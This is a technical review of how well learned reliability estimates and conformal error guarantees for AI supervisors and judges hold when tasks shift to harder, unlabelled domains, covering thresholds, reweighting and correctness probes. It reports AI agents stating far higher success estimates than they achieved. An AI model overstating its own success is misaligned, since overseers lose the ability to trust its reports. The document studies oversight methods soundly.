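# Do learned estimates of a supervisor's reliability hold on harder tasks without known answers?

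## What a reliability estimate is and what its error guarantee says

Developers of AI systems need to check what those systems produce, both during training and in use. The supervisor is whoever or whatever does the checking, which can be a person, a second AI system acting as judge, or a combination of the two. Supervisors make more mistakes on some cases than on others. A reliability estimate is a learned prediction of how likely the supervisor's verdict on a given case is to be correct. With a good estimate, a developer can accept the verdicts that are probably right and pass the other cases to someone else. Developers fit and test these estimates on tasks whose answers they already know (the labelled domain), then use statistical methods to put an upper limit on the error rate among the accepted verdicts. But the tasks people most want help supervising are often harder ones whose answers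 nobody knows (the target domain), and researchers disagree about whether the limit still holds there.

### A fact-checking system with a threshold

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe a supervisor of this kind, which they built at Google DeepMind to check facts. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro the team had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence and reach a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and on average about 33 of those runs passed an automatic format check. The AI's answer was the majority verdict among the runs that passed, and its confidence was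 the share of them that agreed with that verdict. Because there were only two possible verdicts, this share lay between 0.5 and 1.

To combine AI and human verdicts, the researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence exceeded 0.62 and otherwise took the majority verdict of paid online workers. These workers had no particular background in fact-checking and supplied an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, the human majority on 80.6%, and the combination on 89.3%. The whole gain over the AI alone came from the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, where the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. When people could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had gathered, but not its reasoning or verdict, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

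Jain and colleagues had no separate data on which to choose the threshold, a limitation they point out themselves. They picked 0.62 because combined accuracy peaked around there on the same 1,918 sentences for which they then reported accuracy, so the 89.3% is probably a little too high. In a later round, with the same pool of workers and the same sentences, workers' individual accuracy without assistance rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then the evidence display no longer helped, and on the low-confidence sentences, showing workers the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Workers from earlier rounds could also take part in the round behind the 91.3% figure, so practice may account for part of that gain too.

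### Scores, calibration and ranking

The agreement share in this system is a score, a number that expresses confidence in a verdict. Other scores include the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, a percentage that it states in words, and the output of a separate classifier. A score is calibrated if verdicts given probability p are correct in a share p of cases, so four in five verdicts marked 80% are right. A score can look like a probability and still be badly calibrated. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents estimated, after finishing their tasks, how likely they were to have succeeded. Gemini's estimates averaged 77%, but its actual success rate was 22%.

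Once a developer sets a threshold on the score, the acceptance rate is the share of cases that pass it, and the selective risk is the error rate among those cases. For the AI's verdicts in the fact-checking system, the acceptance rate was 85% (1,638 of 1,918), and the published accuracies imply a selective risk of about 8%. Selective prediction, the field that studies the trade-off between the two, goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on classifiers that may decline to answer, which covered the case where the underlying probabilities are fully known. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) formally defined both quantities and studied which combinations of them a learner can achieve. Many papers call the acceptance rate "coverage", which means something else in conformal prediction.

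A score can also be good at ranking verdicts. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. A score that ranks well can still be poorly calibrated, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but verdicts that were scored 90% are now scored 45%. A well-calibrated score can also be useless for ranking. If every verdict of the DeepMind rater were scored 87.7%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated on those sentences but would not help distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

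In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo choose the better of two summaries and compared two scores for how likely its choice was to match that of most human annotators. The first score was the probability the model gave to its own choice. The second averaged that probability over several prompts, each containing a few worked examples with randomly assigned labels. The AUROC was nearly identical, 0.731 for the plain probability and 0.734 for the average. But the calibration error, the typical gap between the score and the actual rate of agreement, was 0.196 for the plain probability and 0.079 for the average.

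Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that the ideal score for setting a threshold need only put cases in a coherent order. Labelled cases then show how many errors lie above any given threshold, so a developer can safely use a badly calibrated score. A threshold such as 0.62 has no meaning of its own. It marks off a region with few errors only because the labelled cases had few errors there.

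### How to choose a threshold with a guarantee

The obvious method, choosing the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate on the labelled cases is under the limit, fails about half the time because a threshold that looks good on a finite sample often does so by chance. Replacing the observed error rate with an upper bound on the true one fixes this. Jung and colleagues use the following version of the procedure for AI judges.

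1. The developer fixes a limit on the selective risk, say 10%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee will turn out false, say 5%. The developer also sets aside a calibration set, labelled cases that played no part in building the score.
2. Starting from a strict threshold, the developer counts the calibration cases that pass, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. From n and k the developer computes the exact binomial upper bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors in n cases would have a probability of exactly 5%. If the true rate were any higher than b, so good a result would be rarer still.
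4. If b is within the limit, the developer lowers the threshold and counts again. When b exceeds the limit, the search stops, and the last threshold that passed is the one to use.

The bound is easiest to calculate when there are no errors. If the true error rate is b, the probability of n correct verdicts in a row is (1 − b)ⁿ, so the bound is the b that solves (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05. Suppose that 25 calibration cases pass some fixed threshold and every verdict is correct. The bound is then 11.3%, so the threshold fails a 10% limit. Passing that limit takes at least 29 cases without an error, which give a bound of 9.8%, or at least 46 cases with one error. A 1% limit requires 299 cases without an error. These counts include only accepted cases, so a developer whose threshold accepts a third of the cases needs about three times as many labels.

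They also apply to a threshold that the developer fixed before seeing the labels. A developer who tries twenty thresholds and keeps the best is more likely to end up with one that passed by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the permitted failure chance among thresholds listed in advance. With twenty thresholds, each must pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, and the minimum number of error-free cases needed under a 10% error limit rises from 29 to 57. If none passes, the method returns no threshold, which is correct when the score is too weak or there is too little data. Geifman and El-Yaniv make a similar correction but search by repeated halving, which keeps the number of attempts small.

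The step-by-step descent of Jung and colleagues avoids the division. The search can end at a bad threshold only if it first passed the earliest bad threshold on its way down, and the probability of that is at most 5%. However, the search cannot skip over a failure. Very strict thresholds fail simply because they accept only a handful of cases, so the search has to start at a threshold that accepts enough cases.

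Jung and colleagues tested their procedure on comparisons of summaries, aiming for 90% agreement with people and allowing a 10% chance of failure. They ran it on 1,000 random splits of the data, with 500 calibration cases each time. Trusting GPT-4-turbo's stated probability, with the threshold at 0.9, met the target in 42.0% of the runs. Choosing the threshold by the observed error rate met it in 47.5%. The full procedure, with two cheaper judges placed before GPT-4-turbo, met it in 90.8% of the runs while accepting 55.7% of the comparisons. Geifman and El-Yaniv had similar success with image classifiers. On one standard collection of small photographs, they asked for at most 1% error with 99.9% confidence and got 0.92% on new images while accepting 79% of them.

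In both experiments, though, the calibration and test cases came from random splits of a single dataset. The mathematical guarantee applies to exactly this situation, and the tests confirm it only there. The guarantee also covers only errors as the labels define them. Jung and colleagues count a verdict as correct if it agrees with most human annotators, so an error that the annotators share counts as a success.

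The AI in the fact-checking system made about 125 errors in its 1,638 accepted verdicts, which puts the 95% upper bound on its error rate for accepted verdicts at just under 9%. If the researchers had fixed the threshold of 0.62 beforehand, they could have claimed that bound for further sentences from the same source. They chose the threshold on the same sentences, so they cannot strictly claim it, although the correction would be modest with a sample this large. The more serious restriction is that the bound would apply only to sentences from the same source.

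### Exchangeability and the average guarantee

Split conformal prediction gives a related guarantee. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage, rather than accepting or refusing a verdict. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the procedure. The developer fits a model on half of the labelled data. On the other half, the calibration set, the developer measures each case's misfit, which is how badly the true answer fits the model's prediction. With 99 calibration cases and a target coverage of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest misfit. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose misfit is no larger than the cut-off.

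If the new case is like the 99 calibration cases, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90. This holds even for a poor model, which produces large and uninformative sets. The argument does require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source have this property, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool. The binomial bound needs a somewhat stronger assumption. Dong and Shinnou state their assumption as exchangeability, but their proof uses independent draws from a single distribution.

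Coverage is the share of a supervisor's answer sets that contain the truth, while selective risk is its error rate when it commits to a single answer. The error rate on single answers can be higher than the coverage figure suggests. Suppose a supervisor judges whether each sentence is accurate or inaccurate, with 90% coverage, and half of its sets contain both answers. Those sets always include the truth, so all the misses, 10% of all sets, fall in the half with a single answer, where the error rate is therefore 20%. Dong and Shinnou target selective risk because a question-answering system usually has to return one answer or none.

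Both kinds of guarantee are averages, so they can hold overall and still fail for a particular group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate this with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions can be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they are right for enough of the older patients.

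Without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful error guarantee for every individual case. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, which Barber and colleagues restate, shows that any method with such a guarantee must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every point, unless particular inputs recur with positive probability. This is because a finite sample can never rule out an abrupt change at exactly the input in question. Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. This is hardly easier to achieve, since no method does essentially better than the crude one of requiring 99.5% coverage overall, which produces very wide intervals. Developers can, however, calibrate each group separately if they name the groups in advance and have enough labelled cases from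 each.

Hard tasks are one such group. Suppose nine in ten accepted verdicts concern easy tasks and are wrong 5% of the time, while the rest concern hard tasks and are wrong half the time. The overall error rate is 9.5%, which satisfies a 10% limit. In a domain with only the hard tasks, the error rate would be 50%. The supervisor would be no worse at those tasks than before, but the limit held only for the original mix of easy and hard tasks.

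### Three ways in which the target domain can differ

Statisticians call this change a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the chance of being correct on any given input does not. The threshold is wrong because the calibration set contains too many easy cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show this effect in conformal prediction with two groups of cases, one with small misfits and one with large. If the small-misfit group is more common in calibration than in use, the threshold is too low, and the prediction sets leave out the true answer more often than they should.

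In a label shift, the share of correct answers changes, but what correct and incorrect answers look like does not. For a reliability estimate, the "label" is whether the supervisor's verdict is right. In the fact-checking results, about 90% of the AI's correct verdicts passed the threshold, and so did about 53% of its wrong ones. If the AI were wrong on 40% of a new batch of sentences instead of 12%, and those two pass rates stayed the same, the selective risk would rise from about 8% to about 28% because there would be more wrong verdicts to let through. The AUROC would not change, since the score would still separate right verdicts from wrong ones as well as before.

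A conditional shift is a change in the chance of being correct for the same input or the same score. The practice effect among the DeepMind workers is a real, benign example. The sentences were identical, but the people judging them were right 82.7% of the time instead of 75.1%. The accuracy that goes with a given score can also change. If the AI's runs agreed on harder sentences because they all repeated the same mistake, an agreement share of 0.9 would go with a much lower accuracy than it did on the original 1,918. This change could not be detected from the inputs alone.

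A move to harder tasks can involve all of these at once. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for very capable systems in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They do not expect an AI judge to generalise perfectly to arbitrary questions, so they want its uncertainty to reflect its limits, including on inputs unlike its training data. They add that training a judge on the target distribution with a suitable loss function calibrates it automatically, but that judges made from general-purpose language models do not get this benefit.

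Like every remedy discussed so far, training on the target distribution requires labels from it. With a few dozen to a few hundred labelled cases from the target domain, a developer could rerun the threshold procedure on them, and it would hardly matter which kind of shift had occurred. But expert labels become harder to obtain as tasks get harder. If there are none, what does a guarantee from the labelled domain still imply about errors in the target domain?

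## The view that reweighting the labelled cases preserves the guarantee

One answer, from statisticians who study covariate shift, is that a developer can preserve the full guarantee without any labels from the target domain by weighting the labelled cases so that together they resemble the target.

The case for this view is strongest when the supervisor is an AI judge that its developer has stopped training, because such a judge behaves the same way in every domain. If it misjudges a certain kind of proof 20% of the time in the labelled domain, it will misjudge that kind of proof 20% of the time in the target domain too. Only the frequency of such proofs changes, and the developer can measure that from the inputs alone, then reweight the labelled cases to match. Pollsters similarly give each young respondent more weight when their sample contains too few young people.

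### How labelled errors give the target error rate

An input x is everything the supervisor sees, including the task, the AI system's answer and any supporting evidence. Let p(x) be x's share of the labelled domain and q(x) its share of the target domain. The supervisor's error rate in the target domain is the sum, over all inputs, of q(x) times the chance that the supervisor is wrong on x in that domain. Three steps turn this into a sum that a developer can calculate.

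1. Assume that the chance of being wrong on a given input is the same in both domains, and call it e(x). This is the covariate shift assumption. The target error rate is now the sum of q(x)e(x), and the developer can learn about e(x) from labelled cases.
2. Multiply and divide each term by p(x), which gives p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × e(x). The division is legitimate only if p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. In other words, every kind of target case must also occur in the labelled domain, a condition known as overlap.
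3. Call the ratio q(x)/p(x) the density ratio, w(x). It says how much more common an input is in the target domain than in the labelled one. The sum is now an average over the labelled domain, in which each error counts w(x) times.

The target error rate exactly equals the weighted error rate in the labelled domain. To get the selective risk, the developer uses the same weights and divides the weighted errors among the accepted cases by the total weight of those cases.

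Suppose a supervisor's accepted verdicts are wrong 1% of the time on easy cases and 20% of the time on hard ones. Easy cases make up 90% of accepted cases in the labelled domain and 30% in the target domain. The error rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% in the labelled domain and 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.3% in the target domain. The density ratio is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 for an easy case and 0.7/0.1 = 7 for a hard one. A sample of 1,000 accepted labelled cases would contain about 9 errors on easy cases and 20 on hard ones. Weighting each error by its density ratio gives 9 × 1/3 + 20 × 7 = 143 per 1,000, which is the target error rate of 14.3%.

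An unweighted test would have been misleading, because 29 errors in 1,000 cases give a 95% upper bound of about 4%, and the threshold would have passed a 5% limit. With weighting, the developer can see that this threshold fails and look for a stricter one that passes, if there is one. Weighting doesn't make the supervisor any better at hard cases.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because nearly all the information about the target now comes from the 100 hard cases. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example that is 1,000²/5,000, so the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 200 unweighted ones. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for 1,000 labelled cases from the target domain. If the labelled domain were 99% easy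 and the target 99% hard, the same 1,000 labels would be equivalent to about 10.

The binomial bound applies to a count of errors among equally weighted cases, so it can't be used directly on a weighted average. One solution is to discard cases at random until the rest match the target mix. In the example, the developer keeps every hard case and one easy case in 21, which leaves about 143 cases, 30% of them easy. These are draws from the target mix, so the ordinary bound applies to them. If 20 of them are errors, the bound is about 20%. So if both assumptions hold and the weights are right, the guarantee carries over but is looser.

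The choice of x that best satisfies one assumption makes the other harder to satisfy. If x is the full text that a frozen judge reads, the chance of error given x can hardly change, but long texts almost never recur, so there is little or no overlap. If x is just the label "easy" or "hard", there is plenty of overlap, but the covariate shift assumption then requires hard cases in the target domain to be no harder than hard cases in the labelled one. If the supervisor gets 40% of the hard target cases wrong, instead of 20% as in the labelled domain, the true error rate is 28.3%, but the weighted estimate is still 14.3%. With human supervisors, the chance of error can change even when x is the full text, because people can improve with practice, as the DeepMind fact-checkers did.

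Overlap has a close parallel in medicine, which Lei and Candès discuss in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020). To estimate what a treatment would do across a whole population, a statistician can weight each treated patient by one over the chance that such a patient receives the treatment. If some kind of patient never receives it, that chance is zero, and weighting cannot reveal the effect on them without further modelling assumptions. Having a known answer corresponds to receiving the treatment. If experts cannot settle a certain kind of task at all, there are no labelled tasks of that kind to weight.

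### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues built these weights into conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). The faster, split form of their method works as follows for a target coverage of 90%.

1. The developer fits a model and measures the misfits in the calibration set, as in the ordinary method.
2. The developer collects unlabelled inputs from the target domain and trains a classifier to tell them apart from the labelled domain's inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability c of coming from the target, its weight is the odds, c/(1 − c).
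3. For each new case, the developer adds up the weights of all the calibration cases and of the new case, and works out each one's share of the total. The new case's own misfit is unknown, so its share counts as infinitely large misfit.
4. The cut-off is the smallest misfit at which the shares add up to 90%, and it determines the prediction set in the usual way.

With equal numbers of inputs from the two domains in the running example, a perfect classifier would give a hard case a probability of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875 of coming from the target domain. The odds are then 7, which is the correct weight. With unequal numbers, all the odds change by the same factor, which cancels out when each weight is divided by the total.

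The proof adapts the argument for the ordinary method. If the calibration cases and the new case are mixed together without labels showing which is new, exchangeability makes each case equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability is instead proportional to the density ratio, so an input seven times as common in the target domain as in the source domain is seven times as likely to be the new case as an input equally common in both. The weights therefore give the exact probability that the new case's misfit falls at each position in the order.

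If the new case alone holds more than 10% of the total weight, the cut-off is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. That could happen in the running example with 50 calibration cases, 5 of them hard, because a new hard case would hold 7/57 of the weight, or about 12%. When overlap is missing, the method with the true weights also returns every answer, so the guarantee still holds but the developer learns nothing from it.

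Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. In each of 5,000 trials, they calibrated on a random quarter of the data and created a shift by resampling part of the remainder with known weights. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted cases but only 82.2% of shifted ones. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and using weights estimated by either of two kinds of classifier raised it to 91.0%. Coverage with reweighting varied more from trial to trial than coverage without a shift. Ordinary conformal prediction varied as much when the researchers cut its calibration set to the effective sample size.

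This demonstrates the theorem cleanly, but it is an easy test of whether the assumptions hold in practice. The researchers built the shift themselves, so the covariate shift assumption was true by construction, and one of the classifiers had exactly the right mathematical form. Even with five variables, the other classifier, a random forest, sometimes estimated the probability of the target domain as exactly 1, which gives an infinite weight, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 0.99.

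Lei and Candès showed that errors in the weights reduce coverage by at most half the average absolute error over the labelled domain. Suppose the developer in the running example believes that 50% of target cases are hard when 70% are. The estimated weights are then 0.56 for easy cases and 5 for hard ones, instead of 0.33 and 7. The average error is 0.4, so 90% coverage could drop to 70%. The actual loss is usually smaller, but the developer can't calculate even the upper limit without the true weights.

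The theorem also assumes that the target distribution is fixed in advance. Prinster and colleagues point out in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) that this rules out a target that depends on how the labelled data turned out. A developer who uses the calibrated supervisor to decide which tasks come next would break this condition.

Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) with a version for label shift, in which the weights depend on the true label instead of the input. For a reliability estimate, the developer then has to know how much more common wrong verdicts are in the target domain. The developer could try to estimate this from the acceptance rate. If the fact-checking system's acceptance rate fell from 85% to 75% on new sentences, and its pass rates stayed at about 90% for right verdicts and 53% for wrong ones, about 40% of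 the new verdicts would have to be wrong. But if wrong verdicts on the new sentences were more convincing and passed 70% of the time, the acceptance rate with 40% of verdicts wrong would be 82%, and the same calculation would suggest that only 22% were wrong.

### Guarantees when the shift is not known exactly

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for one type of shift and needs an accurate measurement of it. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take a different approach. They allow any kind of shift, including a change in the supervisor's accuracy on identical inputs, and calculate how much coverage it can cost. The developer chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, giving more weight to cases that seem closer to the target. Coverage is then at least

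90% − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the misfits before and after calibration case i and the new case swap places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Because the formula uses only the misfits, a change in the inputs that doesn't affect them doesn't weaken the guarantee. If there was no shift, every dᵢ is 0 and the full 90% guarantee holds, which isn't so when the weights come from an imperfect classifier.

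For independent cases, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the distance between the distributions of case i and the target. If t is 0.05 for every calibration case, the loss in coverage is at most 10 percentage points. But in the running example the two mixes are 0.6 apart, so with equal weights the bound guarantees only 6% coverage.

Barber and colleagues tested their method on Australian electricity records, predicting how much power passed between two states. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of cases instead of the intended 90%. Weighting each observation 1% less than the one after it raised coverage to 89.0%. Conditions changed gradually and true values kept arriving, so recent labelled cases were always close to the next one. A developer could similarly give the hardest labelled tasks the most weight, assuming they are nearest to the target. That would help if difficulty rises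 smoothly from one domain to the next, but the distances dᵢ depend on misfits in the target domain, which nobody can compute without answers. Barber and colleagues say that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case comes from a distribution unlike anything in the labelled data.

Developers can also use a method from *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) that maintains coverage under every shift up to a chosen size. Cauchois and colleagues don't rely on covariate shift because, they argue, real shifts rarely take such a simple form. They cite work by Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the test sets of two standard image collections by following the original procedures. Published classifiers made 50% to 100% more errors on the new images.

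The calculation is simple, because protecting against the worst shift of a given size amounts to using a stricter cut-off. One allowed measure of size is half the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1. Moving from 90% easy cases to 80% is then a shift of 0.06. To keep 90% coverage under every shift that large, the developer must place the cut-off at the 96.3rd percentile of the calibration misfits instead of the 90th. The running example's move from 90% to 30% is a shift of 2, which requires a cut-off at the 99.8th percentile. With 1,000 calibration cases, that is one of the two or three largest misfits, so the prediction sets would be very large.

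This protection also covers conditional shift and requires no inputs from the target domain, but the developer has to know the size of the shift. Cauchois and colleagues suggest searching the labelled data for sizeable regions where the misfits are worst and choosing a shift size that would maintain coverage there. They describe this procedure as heuristic. It is sensible if the target is no worse than the worst region of the labelled domain, but there is little reason to expect that for tasks too hard for anyone to have labelled.

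### Versions for language models

The weights are much harder to estimate for language models than for data with five measurements of a wing section. Texts vary in so many ways that a good classifier can nearly always tell two domains apart, which leads to extreme weights and prediction sets that contain every answer. Three recent methods deal with this by describing each text in less detail, and they differ in what the developer must know about the target domain.

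*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a batch of unlabelled prompts from the target domain. The method converts each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then trains the domain classifier on those numbers. It also replaces the new case's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that one unusual prompt cannot make the cut-off infinite. This makes the sets more useful, but the original method needed infinite cut-offs to stay valid without overlap. The paper's theorem, which extends the one by Barber and colleagues, guarantees 90% minus a penalty. The penalty is small if prompts with similar meanings have similar misfits, but the developer cannot calculate it without target labels.

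Lin and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with six options per question. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and for 16 open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are now several generations old. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well below 90% coverage on some pairs, and several models did so on more than half. Weighting raised the median coverage for every model but made the sets somewhat larger. It helped most on the pairs where ordinary coverage was worst and changed little where coverage was already adequate, so it did not simply enlarge every set by the same amount. The results were similar with other classifiers and other ways of representing meaning. However, the experiment only changed the subject between exam questions with known answers, so it is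 weaker evidence about questions beyond the range of the exam.

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, assume that the target is a new mixture of domains that all appear in the labelled data, though the developer need not know the proportions. If the labelled cases are marked by domain, a classifier can estimate which domain each new input belongs to, and the calibration cases from that domain receive more weight. The coverage proof requires the classifier's probabilities to be right on average among inputs that get the same output, for every possible target mixture. A variant averages the probabilities over a batch of target inputs, so only the overall averages need to be right.

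In a test on images from 26 domains, both versions stayed close to the intended 95% coverage across 100 mixtures of those domains, while ordinary conformal prediction fell short on some. Calibrating for the hardest domain alone always gave enough coverage, but far more than necessary.

Wang and colleagues also propose a method for labelled data that doesn't record which domain each case came from. It keeps the labelled cases closest in meaning to the new input and weights them by similarity, but it has no proof of coverage. They used it to detect false answers from Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on a mixture of trivia questions and school mathematics problems. The aim was to flag a chosen share of the false answers whatever the mixture. Both the weighted and the ordinary method came near that share on average, but the ordinary one varied more from mixture to mixture. This task is closer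 to supervision than a multiple-choice test is, since the score is used to decide which answers to distrust. But the labelled data contained both trivia and mathematics. A harder domain that is absent from the labelled data is not a mixture of the domains in it, and none of the three methods has a guarantee there.

*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) deals directly with AI judges. The developer sorts inputs into a few groups, such as types of task, and counts how many unlabelled inputs from each domain fall into each group. Because small samples leave each group's share uncertain, the method computes an exact interval for each share and uses these intervals to find the full range of plausible weights. The prediction set includes every answer that any of these weights would admit. For a 90% target, coverage is at least 90% minus three penalties: the chance that the intervals miss the true shares,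 the change in the mix of inputs within groups, and the average change in the judge's accuracy on the same input. The developer chooses the first penalty, but unlabelled data cannot bound the other two.

The main experiment used eight small open judges and 336 artificial shifts, most of which changed the proportions of answers from three language models. The sets could contain "correct", "incorrect" or both.

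| Method | Average coverage | Shifts with coverage below 90% | Sets with a single verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 95.4% | 44 | 34.2% |
| Weighting with the true proportions | 96.4% | 27 | 29.4% |
| Shihab and Afrin's method | 97.3% | 13 | 25.6% |

Much of this improvement comes from extra caution. When Shihab and Afrin ran ordinary conformal prediction with a target of 92.5% instead of 90%, it reached 97.1% coverage with 16 failures and sets of about the same size. But a developer would not know in advance to choose 92.5%, whereas the weighted method uses the counts to set how cautious it is.

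The error rate on single verdicts is again higher than the overall miss rate. The reweighted method missed the correct verdict in 2.7% of cases and gave a single verdict in 25.6%, so about one in ten single verdicts was wrong, compared with roughly one in eight for the ordinary method. These shifts were also designed to meet the method's assumptions. On natural changes of task, coverage still fell below 90% in 48 of 336 transfers.

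## The view that models carry a general signal of correctness

Reweighting cannot help with kinds of task that the labelled domain lacks. Other researchers look for a predictor that does not require reweighting. A language model's internal computations may contain a signal of whether its answer is right, and that signal may take the same form for a trivia question as for a difficult proof. If so, a developer could fit a reliability estimate to the signal on easy tasks and use it on hard ones.

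This in effect makes the strength of an internal signal the new x, the description of a case on which reweighting depends. That strength is a single number, and most of its values will probably occur in both domains, so the overlap condition is easy to meet. Whether reweighting works then depends entirely on the covariate shift assumption, which now requires that a signal of a given strength goes with the same chance of being right on easy tasks and on hard ones.

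### Early results from 2020 and 2022

The idea is older than today's models. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a second, smaller model, called a calibrator, to predict a question-answering system's errors. Its training data included the system's mistakes on one unfamiliar dataset, and they tested it on questions that came partly from another. With the calibrator, the system could answer 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% using its own raw probabilities. So training on one kind of unfamiliar question helped with a different kind. But both figures use the threshold that gives 80% accuracy on the test questions, which a developer could not find without the answers to those questions.

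In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were less well calibrated there. The models in both studies are long out of date, but the gap between ranking and calibration has also appeared in newer models.

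### How a correctness probe works

Most recent experiments use probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Each layer produces a list of these numbers, often several thousand long, for every token (a word or part of a word). A developer builds a correctness probe in four steps.

1. The developer runs the model on tasks with known answers and marks each of its answers right or wrong.
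2. For each task, the developer saves the activations h from one layer at one token, such as the last token of the question or of the answer.
3. The developer fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. Here w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
4. On a new task, the developer runs the model, applies the same formula and uses the result as the score.

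The weights w define a direction in the space of activations. If models carried a general signal of correctness, one such direction would separate right answers from wrong ones on every kind of task.

What a probe can estimate depends on which token it reads. A probe at the end of the question estimates how likely the model is to succeed, but it gives the same score to every answer the model might produce. A probe at the end of the answer can distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. For an AI judge, the "question" includes the work under review and the "answer" is the verdict, so either kind of probe could serve as a reliability estimate. However, the experiments below test models on their own answers to exam-style questions and on programs they have written, so applying the results to judges is an extrapolation.

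Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 ways of summarising a model's internal state and found that a probe needed only 128 to 256 labelled answers to reach most of the achievable performance. Probes are therefore attractive for tasks with even a few hundred labels, but how they perform on tasks without any is an open question.

### Harder tasks in the same subject

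The most direct test is in mathematics, which has standard datasets of increasing difficulty. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and AIME contains problems from a harder American competition for strong secondary-school students. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built probes for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, usually with several provisional answers along the way. They split each chain where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, had another model grade the provisional answer in each piece, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of the piece.

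The results below are for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic problems. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the calibration error.

| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
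| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

Probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH work almost as well on the other dataset. On AIME, the MATH probe still ranks answers fairly well, scoring not far below the 0.80 of a probe trained on AIME. But its probabilities are off by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the AIME probe. The logic probe ranks AIME answers as well as the AIME probe does, but its calibration on AIME is the worst in the table.

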